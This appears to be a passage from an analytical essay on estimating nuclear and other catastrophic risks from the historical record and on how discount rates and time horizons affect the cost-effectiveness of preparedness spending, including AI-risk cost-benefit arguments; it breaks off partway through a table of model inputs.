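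A beta distribution does the same for a continuous range of possible risks. It has two parameters, α and β, and its mean is α/(α + β). Each year with a catastrophe adds 1 to α and each year without one adds 1 to β, so the parameters work roughly like counts of the two kinds of year.

In the food paper, Denkenberger and colleagues describe Sandberg's estimate of nuclear war risk in 2022 as a beta distribution with α = 1 and β = 142. Its mean is 1/143, or 0.70%. After t more quiet years, the mean is 1/(143 + t):

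| Further quiet years | Estimated annual risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70% |
| 20 | 0.61% |
| 50 | 0.52% |
| 100 | 0.41% |
| 149 | 0.34% |

The model extends the series to 149 years, the upper end of Sandberg's horizon, and averages it. The average is 0.48%, which the paper rounds to 0.5%.

The chance that no war happens in T years is the product 142/143 × 143/144 × 144/145 and so on, which simplifies to 142/(142 + T). Over 150 years this is 49%, so the chance of at least one war is 51%. With a constant annual risk of 0.70%, it would be 65%.

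Both calculations start from the same first-year estimate, but their results differ because 0.70% is an average over lower and higher possible risks. If the true risk is high, a war will probably come early, and only the first one counts, while if it is low, most of the 150 years will pass without a war. An uncertain risk therefore always gives a lower chance of at least one catastrophe than a known risk with the same mean.

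Updating on the past is uncontroversial in principle because those years were quiet, but future years may not be. If a war came next year, the same rule would double Sandberg's estimate, to 2/144. The estimates after a quiet year and after a war, weighted by the probability of each, average exactly 0.70%, so today's best forecast of the risk in 2080 is still 0.70%. It falls to 0.5% only if we assume that no war happens before then. Denkenberger and colleagues make that assumption, which is why they call their average a lower bound.

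How much this matters depends on whether wars can recur. Multiplying the average annual risk of 0.48% by 75 years, Sandberg's mean horizon, gives 36%. The exact chance of at least one war in that time is 75/217, or 35%, so the paper's shortcut is very good if only the first war counts. Averaging over all 150 years understates the risk in the earlier ones, but multiplying overstates the total, and the two errors nearly cancel. If wars could recur and the plan helped in each, the right multiplier would be the expected number of wars, 75 × 0.70%, or 0.52, and the paper's figure would be almost a third too low.

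### Where the starting estimate comes from

The value β = 142 has a larger effect than the updating, and the paper's explanation doesn't lead to that value. According to Denkenberger and colleagues, a "maximum entropy" prior and 77 years without nuclear war give a mean of about 0.7%. The maximum entropy prior for a probability is uniform. It treats every value between 0 and 100% as equally likely, which corresponds to α = 1 and β = 1. Adding 77 years without nuclear war gives β = 78 and a mean of 1/79, or 1.3%. Reaching β = 142 this way would take 141 such years.

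Denkenberger has elsewhere explained that Sandberg adjusted the figure downward, from about 1.4% to 0.7%. One reason for such an adjustment is that the figure is based on the years without any use of nuclear weapons in war, but only some nuclear wars would be full-scale exchanges between the United States and Russia. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* combines historical evidence, expert views and forecasts to estimate a yearly chance of about 1.1% for any nuclear war and 0.38% for one between those two countries. On those estimates, halving the figure is a moderate correction, but it is a judgement that can't be derived from the record of years without nuclear war alone.

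Without the adjustment, the chance of at least one war would be 49% instead of 35% over 75 years, and 66% instead of 51% over 150 years.

The choice of prior has an effect of similar size. A uniform prior starts from an average annual risk of 50%, which no one believes, and 77 observations are too few to remove its influence completely. The Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative with α and β both equal to ½, gives 0.64% after the same 77 years, half the uniform prior's estimate. Analysts who report a risk of 0.7% based on a record with no catastrophes should therefore treat anything from about half to twice that value as equally compatible with the record.

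### The dispute over a 7% annual risk

The critic objected to the upper figure of 7% a year in the interim food model. That figure came from Barrett and colleagues, and what they meant by it matters for the objection.

The model estimates the risk that the United States or Russia would launch missiles because it mistakenly believed it was under attack. American warning staff held between 43 and 255 low-level conferences a year about possible missile signals from 1977 to 1983, and up to two a year about more serious ones. No American alarm is known to have reached the highest level, at which the president decides whether to launch. One Russian alarm came close to the equivalent level in 1995, after the launch of a Norwegian scientific rocket. The model multiplies the rates of such alarms by the chance that an alarm escalates and the chance that leaders then launch. It also includes nuclear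 terrorism that a government might mistake for an attack by the other country.

The resulting annual risk has a median of 0.9% and a mean of 2%, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. Barrett and colleagues therefore thought there was a one-in-twenty chance that the true risk was above 7%, and did not offer that figure as a best estimate.

They also compared the model with the historical record. The warning systems they modelled had been in place for 37 years without a nuclear war, so a standard test at 95% confidence would reject a best estimate only if it exceeded 8% a year. Their mean of 2% is well below that, but they acknowledge that the test is weak. Even if the true risk were 7% a year, there would be a 7% chance of going 37 years without a nuclear war.

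By 2022 the quiet period had lasted 47 years. The chance of so long a quiet period is about 3% if the annual risk is 7%, and 65% if it is 0.9%, so the evidence favours the lower figure by about twenty to one. Over the 75 years that the critic cited, a 7% risk would leave only a 0.4% chance of no war. But some of those years predate the systems that Barrett and colleagues modelled, so the 47-year record is the fairer comparison. It makes a 7% risk much less plausible but doesn't rule it out.

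Denkenberger and colleagues made this correction in the 2022 paper. They fitted a beta distribution to the interval of 0.02% to 7%, which gave α = 0.61, β = 30.19 and a mean of 2.0%. Adding 47 quiet years raises β to 77.19 and lowers the mean to just under 0.8%. Over a further 49 quiet years, the mean averages about 0.6%, the figure in the survey model.

The critic was therefore right about the upper end of the range. But the correction probably goes too far, because the original model already used part of the record of years without a war. Barrett and colleagues based the chances of escalation and launch partly on how rarely alarms had escalated and on the fact that no leader had launched. The absence of a war since 1975 largely follows from those same facts, so updating the final result on that absence counts some of the evidence twice and pushes the estimate too low.

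The survey model also covers only one route to a large war, a launch by mistake between the United States and Russia. It excludes a deliberate first strike, an accidental explosion and any war with China. Denkenberger and colleagues say that including these would raise the probability significantly, and that they left them out to avoid overclaiming. They mention a count in which 12 of 16 shifts in which country was most powerful led to war, but warn against applying that rate literally to the present. The reused evidence and the excluded routes both bias the estimate downward, so 0.6% is a low figure for all full-scale nuclear wars if the rest of the model is right.

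### Risks that rise or come in bursts

Beta updating assumes that the true annual risk is constant but unknown. If the risk is changing, a long quiet period is weaker evidence about the coming decades. A risk that starts at 0.5% and grows by 2% a year gives a 35% chance of at least one catastrophe in 50 years, compared with 22% at a constant 0.5%. The annual risk would reach about 1.3% in year 50, but an analyst who relied on the quiet record would have been lowering the estimate throughout.

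The actual risk also falls only if something reduces it. Barrett and colleagues estimate that if the United States and Russia credibly moved their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have longer to check an alarm, and the median annual risk of inadvertent nuclear war would drop from 0.9% to 0.3%. That drop would triple the cost per life saved of a plan to prepare for such a war. Another decade without war, but with no such change, would raise the cost per life saved much less.

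Nuclear risk is also very uneven over time. Barrett and colleagues assume that a crisis on the scale of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis most likely occurs about once in 50 years and lasts 13 to 30 days. On their average inputs, the United States and Russia spend the equivalent of about 14 hours a year in such a crisis. Those hours account for roughly half of the modelled risk, which makes a day of crisis several hundred times as dangerous as an ordinary day.

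If this is right, six decades without another Cuban missile crisis are good evidence about the risk in ordinary years but poor evidence about the risk during a crisis, because in most of those years leaders never had to respond to an alarm when they already expected an attack. The evidence that a crisis is unlikely to end in catastrophe comes from the few crises that have ended peacefully.

Estimates made during a crisis can therefore be far higher than the long-run average, but they are hard to trust. Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* reports estimates, including 10–20%, 16.8% and 20–25%, that commentators gave in 2022 after Russia retaliated for the attack on the Kerch Bridge to Crimea. The article argues that some were probably inflated to create urgency and press governments to act.

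The peaceful outcome is only weak evidence about who was right. A forecaster who put the risk at 10% gave peace a 90% chance, and one who put it at 1% gave it a 99% chance, so peace favours the second by only 1.1 to one. Yet the disagreement matters a great deal for preparedness, because a single episode with a 10% risk contributes as much expected harm as 20 years at 0.5%. A food plan that is ready before the next crisis could therefore be worth far more than one that is ready just after it.

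### Evidence from survivors

A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave no one to look back on it, so an unbroken run of quiet years might be poor evidence that such catastrophes are rare. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) named this effect in *Anthropic shadow*. Sandberg also supplied the beta distribution with 142 quiet years.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the idea with a small model. Let P be the probability that a catastrophe happened in some past period and Q the probability that humans survive it. Among the histories that leave somebody to look back, the share that contains a catastrophe is

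PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

The share of survivors' histories that contain a catastrophe is lower than P whenever Q is below 100%. With P = 30% and Q = 10%, that share is only 4%, and survivors who used it as their estimate of the risk would badly underestimate it. With Q = 90%, the share is 28%, so the bias would be slight.

The size of the effect thus depends on whether anyone would be left. It is largest for events that would destroy the whole planet, such as a collapse of the vacuum of space. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argue that Earth's long survival can't show that such events are rare, because observers exist only in places that escaped them. They instead used the ages of planets to derive an upper bound of one such event per billion years, for causes outside human control. If these events were frequent, most observers would live on planets that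 formed early, before disaster could strike, but Earth formed relatively late.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the claim that unobservable catastrophes bias estimates from the historical record. Much of the disagreement is about whether analysts may count survival as evidence. An analyst who takes the existence of observers as given learns nothing from the absence of an event that would have killed them all. But survival is more likely where the risk is low, so an analyst who may count it as evidence learns as much from years without a catastrophe as anyone else does.

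The shadow argument makes little practical difference to most preparedness estimates. Food plans are meant for catastrophes with survivors, and even a famine that killed most people would leave some to record it. The argument could justify a somewhat higher estimate of nuclear risk than the years without nuclear war suggest, but only to the extent that a nuclear war in those years would have caused extinction. It does matter for an estimate that counts mainly the small chance of extinction, because no historical record could contain human extinction.

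### Preparations that nobody uses

The cost per life saved already accounts for the probability that a plan is used, so a chance of use below 10% is not by itself a reason not to prepare. A plan with a 1% chance of saving a billion people has the same expected benefit as one that is certain to save 10 million.

People buy insurance that they hope never to claim on, and they pay more for it than they expect to get back, because a payout after a fire is worth more to them than the same money in an ordinary year. Preparedness has a similar advantage. Food, radios and working plans are worth most when everything else has failed, and the basic formula leaves out what survivors would gain from them when it measures only deaths.

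A government that prepares for several dangers is more likely to need at least one of its plans than a government that prepares for only one. If it makes plans for ten independent catastrophes, each with a 0.5% annual risk, and each plan lasts 20 years, there is a 63% chance that it will need at least one of them. Having more plans doesn't make any single plan more cost-effective, but officials could expect the programme as a whole to be of some use.

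Twenty years without a catastrophe would also be a poor reason to drop a preparedness plan. They would lower Sandberg's estimate of the annual risk from 0.70% to 0.61%, so if the harm the plan could avert had not changed, renewing it for another year would still be worth about 88% as much as the first year.

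## Which discount rate applies, and how much does it matter?

A discount rate lowers the weight of a benefit by a fixed percentage for every year that people have to wait for it. At a rate r, a benefit in year t counts for 1/(1 + r)^t as much as the same benefit today. At 3.5%, saving two lives in 20 years' time therefore counts about as much as saving one now. If a preparation has the same expected benefit in each of T years, its discounted total equals

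(1 − e^(−rT)) / r

full years. Here are the results for three horizons:

| Discount rate | 20 years | 75 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 75 | 100 |
| 1.5% | 17.3 | 45.0 | 51.8 |
| 2% | 16.5 | 38.8 | 43.2 |
| 3% | 15.0 | 29.8 | 31.7 |
| 3.5% | 14.4 | 26.5 | 27.7 |
| 7% | 10.8 | 14.2 | 14.3 |

The $100 million preparation that saves lives at $100 each over 20 years before discounting would cost $121 per life at a discount rate of 2%, $139 at 3.5% and $186 at 7%. These differences are small compared with the tenfold difference between published estimates of the annual risk. Over a century, though, raising the rate from 2% to 7% removes two thirds of the benefit.

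A high rate also makes the choice of horizon matter less. Without discounting, Sandberg's 75 years are worth 3.75 times as much as 20 years, but the ratio falls to 1.8 at 3.5% and 1.3 at 7%. At 7%, a preparation that lasted forever would be worth the same as 14.3 undiscounted years.

The discount rate applies to the delay between a catastrophe and its consequences, as well as to the delay before the catastrophe. If a famine would set industry back for a century, most of that loss would come decades after the famine, and a 7% rate would remove nearly all of that later loss from the estimate.

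### The parts of the rate

Governments usually build their rates from a rule named after Frank Ramsey, who worked on the economics of saving in the 1920s:

r = δ + μg

The first term, δ, is pure time preference, or impatience. The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and μ measures how fast extra income loses its value as people get richer. If μ is 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. With growth of 2% a year, average consumption doubles in about 35 years, so a pound received then is worth half as much as a pound today.

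Until October 2026 the British government set δ at 0.5%, μ at 1 and g at 2%. It also added 1% for "catastrophic risk", which brought the discount rate to 3.5%, as HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) explains.

Pure time preference makes a famine death in 2045 count for less than one in 2030 only because it comes later. The Treasury guidance gives a plausible range of 0 to 1%, and few economists would claim to have measured it well. The growth term in the discount rate assumes that the people who benefit will be richer than the taxpayers who pay. That is a fair assumption for a railway, but the people a famine plan helps will probably be poorer than they are now.

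The rule is also less exact than it looks. Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) advised the Treasury to lower g to 1.5%, raise μ to 1.25 and subtract 0.5 percentage points for the risk of rare economic disasters. With these changes, the rule gives 1.875% for a risk-free benefit. Freeman and Groom rounded this to 2% after comparing it with government bond yields, a survey and other countries' guidelines.

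Such comparisons must use yields after inflation, because discount rates apply to amounts already adjusted for inflation. Inflation-linked British bonds with 20 years to run yielded 2.2% in June 2026. York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift* mentions a yield of about 5% on five-year government bonds, which is much higher because it includes expected inflation.

### The chance that nobody is left to benefit

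People who think it wrong to discount for impatience may still discount because future people might not exist. The economist Menahem Yaari worked out this argument for individuals in 1965. Someone with a 1% chance of dying each year should give next year's consumption 99% of the weight of this year's, even if they aren't impatient. Yaari also showed that an annuity, which pays more to those who survive, can cancel this effect, but society can't buy an annuity against its own extinction.

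The Stern Review, a 2006 British government study of climate change, rejected on ethical grounds the practice of discounting welfare merely because it comes later. But it included 0.1% a year in its discount rate for the chance of human extinction, which implies a 9.5% chance of extinction within a century. The 1% in the British rate, interpreted the same way, would imply a 63% chance.

Probably few people in government believed that. Freeman and Groom found that the 1% combined existential risk, individual mortality and the risk that a project becomes obsolete, in unspecified proportions. They recommended keeping the number but redefining it as a premium for the fact that most public projects bring their largest benefits when the economy is doing well and people need the money least.

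An analyst who uses the older kind of discount rate can easily count a risk twice. The earlier plan, with a 5% yearly chance of lapsing, has a 9.1% chance of being used before it lapses. If the discount rate includes another 1% for obsolescence, the estimate falls to 7.7%, even though the lapse rate already covers obsolescence.

The catastrophe a plan prepares for can cause the same problem. A food plan would be used in a nuclear war, so the probability of war should not reduce the plan's value through the discount rate. The survival term should cover only events that would leave nobody for the plan to help. *The discount rate is not zero*, an online forum essay, starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six risk of existential catastrophe this century. Spread evenly over the century, that risk is about 0.18% a year, which reduces 20 years of benefits to the equivalent of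 19.6.

A reply to the essay draws on the economist Martin Weitzman's result that the lowest plausible rate has the most influence over long periods. If 1% and 7% are equally likely to be the right rate, a benefit 20 years away has an average weight of 53%, the same as it would have at a known rate of 3.1%. For a benefit 100 years away, the 7% rate gives almost no weight, and the average weight is equivalent to a known rate of 1.7%. Uncertainty about an annual risk has the same effect.

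Official discount rates that decline over time follow this reasoning. The British rate used to drop from 3.5% to 3% after year 30 and to 2.5% after year 75. Freeman and Groom proposed steps of 3%, 2.5% and 2.25%. Even over a century, their declining schedule makes surprisingly little difference, raising the total from 31.7 full years at a constant 3% to 33.3.

### Official rates in 2026

Britain cut its standard discount rate from 3.5% to 3% in the autumn of 2026. The University of York (2026) reported that the Treasury had accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and would review the rate every five years. The revised edition of HM Treasury's *The Green Book*, which departments must follow when they propose significant spending, appeared on 28 October.

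The United States has returned to higher discount rates. Circular A-4, its guidance on regulatory analysis, asks agencies to show results at both 3% and 7%. The 3% rate reflects how people trade present against future consumption, and the 7% rate reflects what private investments earn before tax. In 2023 the Office of Management and Budget replaced both with 2%, but in February 2025 it rescinded that version and reinstated the one from 2003, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews regulations, now uses 7% for its running tally of regulatory costs and savings, according to its *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*.

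Under the change, applicants for BRIC grants, federal money for making communities more resilient to disasters, must again use 7% in their cost-benefit analyses. Michael Baker International's *Tidal Basin-Michael Baker_BRIC_April 30 2026 Webinar* (2026) says projects will need to show stronger and more immediate benefits. The higher rate reduces the value of long-lived projects most. A disaster's rarity doesn't by itself add to the reduction, because protection against a constant annual risk has expected benefits from the first year. When the rate rises from 3% to 7%, a barrier with a 50-year life loses nearly half its present value, while a plan with a 20-year life loses 28%.

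The Office of Management and Budget publishes a third set of American rates in *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (2026). These rates cover decisions such as whether an agency should lease or buy, but not regulations or the cost-benefit analysis of public investment. Despite the title, an analyst shouldn't use them to estimate the cost per life saved by a pandemic stockpile.

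No government set its discount rate with a global famine in mind. According to the British guidance, its rates may not suit aid projects, because growth and catastrophic risk differ between countries. Most of the people resilient foods would save live in countries with very different incomes and growth rates from those of Britain or the United States.

### Discounting lives as well as money

Denkenberger and Pearce counted every future life in full in their 2016 estimate. Until the 2026 reform, the British Treasury told departments to discount effects on life and health, but at 1.5% instead of the standard 3.5%. It left out the 2% for growth on the grounds that an extra year of life, unlike an extra pound, matters just as much to richer people. The guidance on flood-defence grants, *FCERM grant in aid discount rates price indices and capping*, applied the lower rate to risk to life, mental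 health and emergency services, and 3.5% to everything else.

Health is also hard to treat as money because people can't save it. In the York Health Economics Consortium discussion, Hayden Holmes points out that it makes sense to ask people whether they want £100 now or in five years, but hardly makes sense to ask the same about years of healthy life. Holmes adds that many people choosing between whole life courses would accept slightly worse health now to be healthier in old age, which would be a negative rate of time preference.

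Other health economists argue that an analyst who discounts money must discount health at the same rate, because money can buy health now or earn a return and buy more health later. Milton Weinstein and William Stason made this case in 1977. In 1983 Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin described how discounting health at a lower rate than money makes it always look better to postpone a programme. If $100 million earns 3% a year after inflation, it will pay for 3% more of the same programme next year. If a life saved next year also counts as much as a life saved now, waiting a year is better, and the same is true every year after that.

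How strongly this paradox applies to preparedness depends on why the benefits end. If a plan works for 20 years from whenever somebody pays for it, the only loss from waiting a year is the 0.5% chance that the catastrophe comes first. That is less than the 3% return, so the paradox applies in full. But if the plan will be useless after a fixed date 20 years from now, a year's delay removes 5% of the benefit, which is more than the return, so acting now is better. With a 3% return, a donor should wait only while more than about 33 useful years remain. Acting now can therefore still be the better choice under a method that counts lives in full, if something other than the plan's own age will end its usefulness.

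The paradox is also an objection to leaving lives undiscounted only when spending can be postponed. If an official must spend this year's budget on one of two plans that would both start immediately, comparing the plans by undiscounted lives doesn't imply waiting forever.

Freeman and Groom propose a method that largely resolves the disagreement. They would put a monetary value on health in each future year, let that value rise with incomes, and discount it at the standard rate. Under the old rules, the value of health grew by 2% a year and the standard discount rate was 3.5%, so the net rate was about 1.5%, the same as the separate health rate. With the new standard rate of 3%, the net rate would be about 1% if the value of health still grew by 2% a year, or 1.5% if it grew by 1.5%. Because the net rate now depends on how closely the value of health follows income, Freeman and Groom want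 more research on that relationship.

In the example, the cost is $100 per life with no discounting, $110 to $116 at these net rates, and $133 if the analyst discounts lives at the full 3%. None of these figures would change a decision to fund the plan.

The discount rate matters more for estimates in DALYs, because discounting then applies twice. It reduces the weight of a death that comes late in the plan's life, and it also reduces the weight of the years the victim would have lived. At 3%, 30 healthy years count as 19.8. In the example, the cost per DALY doubles from $3.30 to $6.70, while the cost per life rises by only a third. Two estimates of the same plan can therefore differ by a factor of two because one discounts DALYs and the other doesn't, and a reader who compares them should check this before looking for other disagreements.

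### Benefits that arrive when people are poorest

Like an insurance payout, preparedness helps most when people have suddenly become poorer. If μ is 1.25 and a catastrophe halves consumption, an extra pound is worth 2.4 times as much as before.

Freeman and Groom use this argument to recommend a lower rate for what they call social insurance, meaning projects that protect society against severe shocks, such as pandemic preparedness and measures against the largest terrorist attacks. They would discount these projects at 1.5% instead of 3%, falling to 1% after year 30 and 0.75% after year 75. A constant benefit over 100 years would then be worth as much as 57 undiscounted years, compared with 33 at their standard rates. The Treasury would have to approve each case.

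The direction of this change is right, but a lower discount rate is an odd way to make it. The extra value of help in a catastrophe is the same whether the catastrophe comes next year or in 40 years, while the effect of a lower rate builds gradually. Moving from 3% to 1.5% adds 1.5% to the weight of a benefit one year ahead and 34% at 20 years. The increase reaches the factor of 2.4 only after 59 years. For a plan that works for 20 years, the lower rate adds 15% to the total, far less than the argument justifies. An analyst can instead multiply the benefits in the catastrophe by 2.4 and then discount them at the risk-free rate. Freeman and Groom accept adjusting the benefits as valid in principle, but prefer simple rates because departments have to apply them to thousands of projects.

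The insurance argument is also much weaker for lives than for money. A death averted counts the same whatever the survivors' income. In a cost-benefit analysis, the dollar value of a life falls in a catastrophe, because poorer people are willing to pay less for safety, while the value of each dollar rises. If halving incomes makes each dollar worth 2.4 times as much but also halves the value of a statistical life, the argument adds about a fifth to the value of the lives saved, compared with 140% to the value of keeping people's incomes and food supplies going. The argument therefore adds little to estimates that count only deaths.

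The category could easily grow too wide, because the case for a lower rate applies fully only when everyone becomes poorer at once. The British actuarial body IFoA welcomed the category in *Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026) and listed flood defences, climate adaptation and resilient infrastructure as further examples. A flood in one town is a disaster for its residents, but it barely affects the national economy, and the rest of the country can compensate them.

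Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that a society facing several catastrophes should not necessarily avert them all, even if each project passes a cost-benefit test alone. Each large payment leaves people poorer, so the next one hurts more. If averting each of ten catastrophes cost 5% of remaining consumption, people would have given up 40% by the end, and at a μ of 1.25 an extra pound would be worth 1.9 times as much as at the start. This effect is negligible for plans that cost $100 million, but it would matter for a programme that stored years of food for the whole world.

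### Extinction risk and the will to prevent it

The risk of a catastrophe that people would survive lowers the discount rate, because people who may become poor have a reason to save, while the risk of extinction raises it, because nobody would be left to use the savings. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that, because of this second effect, a greater threat of extinction makes people less willing to invest in preventing it.

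In their model, each person has a constant yearly chance m of dying, and humanity has a constant yearly chance M of going extinct. New people arrive at the birth rate b. There is no impatience of any other kind. The weight that each decision-maker gives to next year, compared with this year, is then:

| Whose welfare counts | Weight of next year | If population is constant |
|---|---|---|
| One selfish person | (1 − M)(1 − m) | (1 − M)(1 − m) |
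| A family line or all of society | (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b) | 1 − M |

For society as a whole, the weight settles at this value only in the long run. A selfish person gives the same weight to the risk of dying alone and the risk of dying in an extinction. Someone who cares equally about their descendants can leave individual mortality out of the discount rate if the population is stable, because births replace those who die. They can't leave out extinction risk, because no births follow extinction. Extinction risk therefore raises the discount rate in every version of the model.

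The most patient people therefore react most strongly to a rise in perceived extinction risk. If that risk rises from 0.1% to 0.3% a year, the discounted future shrinks from 1,000 full years to 333 for an altruist in a stable population, but only from 74 to 65 for a selfish person with a 1.25% chance of dying each year.

The mechanism is probably a weak explanation of why governments neglect these risks. Growiec and Prettner cite experiments in which adults discount by about 33% a year on average, and economic models that use about 5%. Adding 0.2 percentage points to either rate hardly changes anyone's choices. Impatience caused by extinction risk also can't explain why governments neglect prevention if they ignore that risk, and Growiec and Prettner note that politicians mostly act as if it were zero.

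The paradox also depends on what the spending does. The model contains no decision about prevention, since M is fixed, and its authors name one exception: people might support a measure if they believed that it would lower the risk. That exception covers most of the cases of interest, because lowering the risk is the purpose of prevention. A simple extension shows how far it goes. Suppose that society discounts at 2% for other reasons, and that every year in which humanity survives has the same value. The discounted future is then worth 1/(0.02 + M) full years. The last two columns show how much a permanent reduction in M would add:

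| Annual extinction risk | Value of the future | Gain from cutting the risk by 0.1 points | Gain from halving the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 45.5 years | 2.2 years | 2.2 years |
| 1% | 33.3 years | 1.1 years | 6.7 years |
| 4% | 16.7 years | 0.3 years | 8.3 years |
| 10% | 8.3 years | 0.1 years | 6.0 years |

A measure that removes a fixed 0.1 percentage points is worth less as the total risk rises, as the paradox predicts. A measure that halves the risk becomes more valuable until the risk reaches almost 3% a year, and only then starts to lose value. (With no other discounting at all, halving the risk permanently would be worth less at every higher level of risk, so the exception depends partly on society being impatient already.)

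Which column applies depends on where the danger comes from. If the risk from engineered pandemics rises, deflecting asteroids becomes less valuable, because it removes the same small risk from a future that is now shorter in expectation. Work that reduces the pandemic risk by a given proportion gains value, because there is more risk to remove. The paradox arises mostly because any single measure is less worthwhile when the dangers it leaves in place are greater.

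Most preparedness is like the asteroid defence, since a plan for feeding survivors does nothing to prevent events that would leave no survivors. But extinction risk only slightly reduces the value of plans that wear out within decades. When a plan already has a 5% chance of lapsing each year, an extinction risk of 0.2% a year lowers its chance of being used from 9.1% to 8.8%.

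## Do short horizons still justify large public spending?

The least favourable assumptions in common use are a ten-year horizon and the 7% American discount rate. Under them, ten years of a constant annual benefit are worth about as much as seven years of it undiscounted. Several recent studies conclude that governments should spend far more on catastrophic risk even under similar assumptions. Their conclusions depend less on the horizon than on how much the spending would reduce the risk, and most of the studies assume the size of that reduction.

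Even with a ten-year period of effectiveness, these studies count about a lifetime of benefits, because the value of a statistical life covers all the years a person has left.

### A ten-year package for the United States

In a 2025 chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis supports much more American spending to reduce catastrophic risk, even if it gives no weight to future generations. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters.

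Most of their probabilities come from Toby Ord, who estimates that over the next 100 years there is a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war, a 3% chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic, and a 10% chance of one from AI. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.90, or 17%, which is 1.85% per decade if spread evenly over the century. If everyone faces the same danger, such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine Americans, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years. That is roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

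The proposed package would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. It includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, safer laboratories, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. Much of this is prevention, and the list contains no food plans. Shulman and Thornley assume that the whole package would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade, about an eighteenth of the total. They then calculate:

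| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fall in the risk of a global catastrophe | 0.1 points |
| Fall in each American's risk of death | 0.055 points |
| Expected American lives saved, out of 330 million people | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after ten years of discounting at 7% | $646 billion |

The benefit is 1.6 times the cost. About 79% of the life-years saved would go to Americans who were alive in 2023, and the benefit to them alone, $510 billion, exceeds the cost.

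Most of these inputs are deliberately unfavourable. The $7 million value per life was the lowest in the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, and the department's main figure was $11.8 million. The calculation also puts all the spending at the start of the decade and all the benefit at the end. With $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the ratio rises to about 4. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more reasonable than 0.1, which raises the ratio to about 20. The lower discount rate multiplies the original ratio by 1.5, the higher value of life by 1.7, and the larger assumed reduction by 5.

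The assumed effect also has the least support. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds that match what we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This helps readers picture a reduction of 0.1 percentage points but adds no evidence for it. With the unfavourable inputs, the package fails the cost-benefit test if the true reduction is below about 0.06 percentage points.

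The assumption that everyone faces the same danger also matters, because the calculation counts only American lives. That assumption may be reasonable for an engineered pandemic, but a famine after a nuclear war would probably kill a larger share of people in poor countries that import food. The United States would also be a likely target in such a war, so it isn't obvious whether the assumption overstates or understates the risk to Americans.

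### Would each part of the package pass?

A commenter on an online version of the chapter objected that governments don't have to buy the whole package. They can choose among its parts, or fund each part up to a certain level. If the whole package only just passes a cost-benefit test, some of it probably fails, and a government that followed the test would spend well under $400 billion.

Suppose the better half of the package costs $200 billion and provides 0.08 of the 0.1 points. On the unfavourable inputs, that half is worth $517 billion. The other half also costs $200 billion but is worth only $129 billion, so the government should leave it out, even though the package as a whole is worth more than it costs.

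Shulman and Thornley's own account of how interventions overlap supports the objection. In their example, a pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but whichever is added second would reduce it by only 0.25, because the first would already have halved the risk.

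Thornley accepted the point and said a more detailed analysis would have to deal with it, but replied that the inputs were very cautious and that each intervention would plausibly pass on more reasonable ones. For instance, the $400 billion is rounded up from $319.6 billion, and the benefits leave out every catastrophe that kills fewer than 5 billion people. In the example above, the weaker half would be worth $319 billion at $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, and would pass. The reply is convincing if the weaker half provides 0.02 points. If it provides 0.01, the weaker half fails again, and nobody has estimates for the separate parts that could show which figure is right.

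The same commenter pointed out that the argument is weaker outside the United States. Britain has about a fifth as many people to benefit, and its government values a life at about a fifth as much, so its benefit-cost ratio would be about 25 times lower. Even the favourable American ratio of 20 would fall to 0.8. A country of Britain's size could justify funding parts of the package, or a share of its total cost, but not the whole package alone.

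Thornley answered that countries could share the cost. Reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save 5 million expected lives worldwide at $80,000 each, far less than most rich countries are willing to pay. The commenter replied that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach. Thornley cited the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as a counterexample, because it was worth its cost to the United States even if no other country joined. The package resembles that treaty only if its benefits to the United States alone exceed its cost, so the case for sharing costs still depends on how much risk the package would remove.

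### What is a 1% risk from AI worth?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from the roughly $10 million at which American agencies value a life. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person, about $85,000. Jones concludes that if the danger from AI lies within the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified, depending on how effectively the money reduces the risk.

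During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP, mostly by limiting their own activity, in response to a disease that killed around 0.3% of the population. Jones doesn't argue that this was the right amount, but the response shows that a society will accept large losses to avoid a risk smaller than the one many experts attribute to AI.

In the full model, people spend a share of their income each year for ten years, and the risk then either kills everyone or passes. Future generations count for nothing, and the discount rate is about 1% a year. These are the main inputs, with the ranges for the simulation:

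| | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without spending | 1% | 0–2% |
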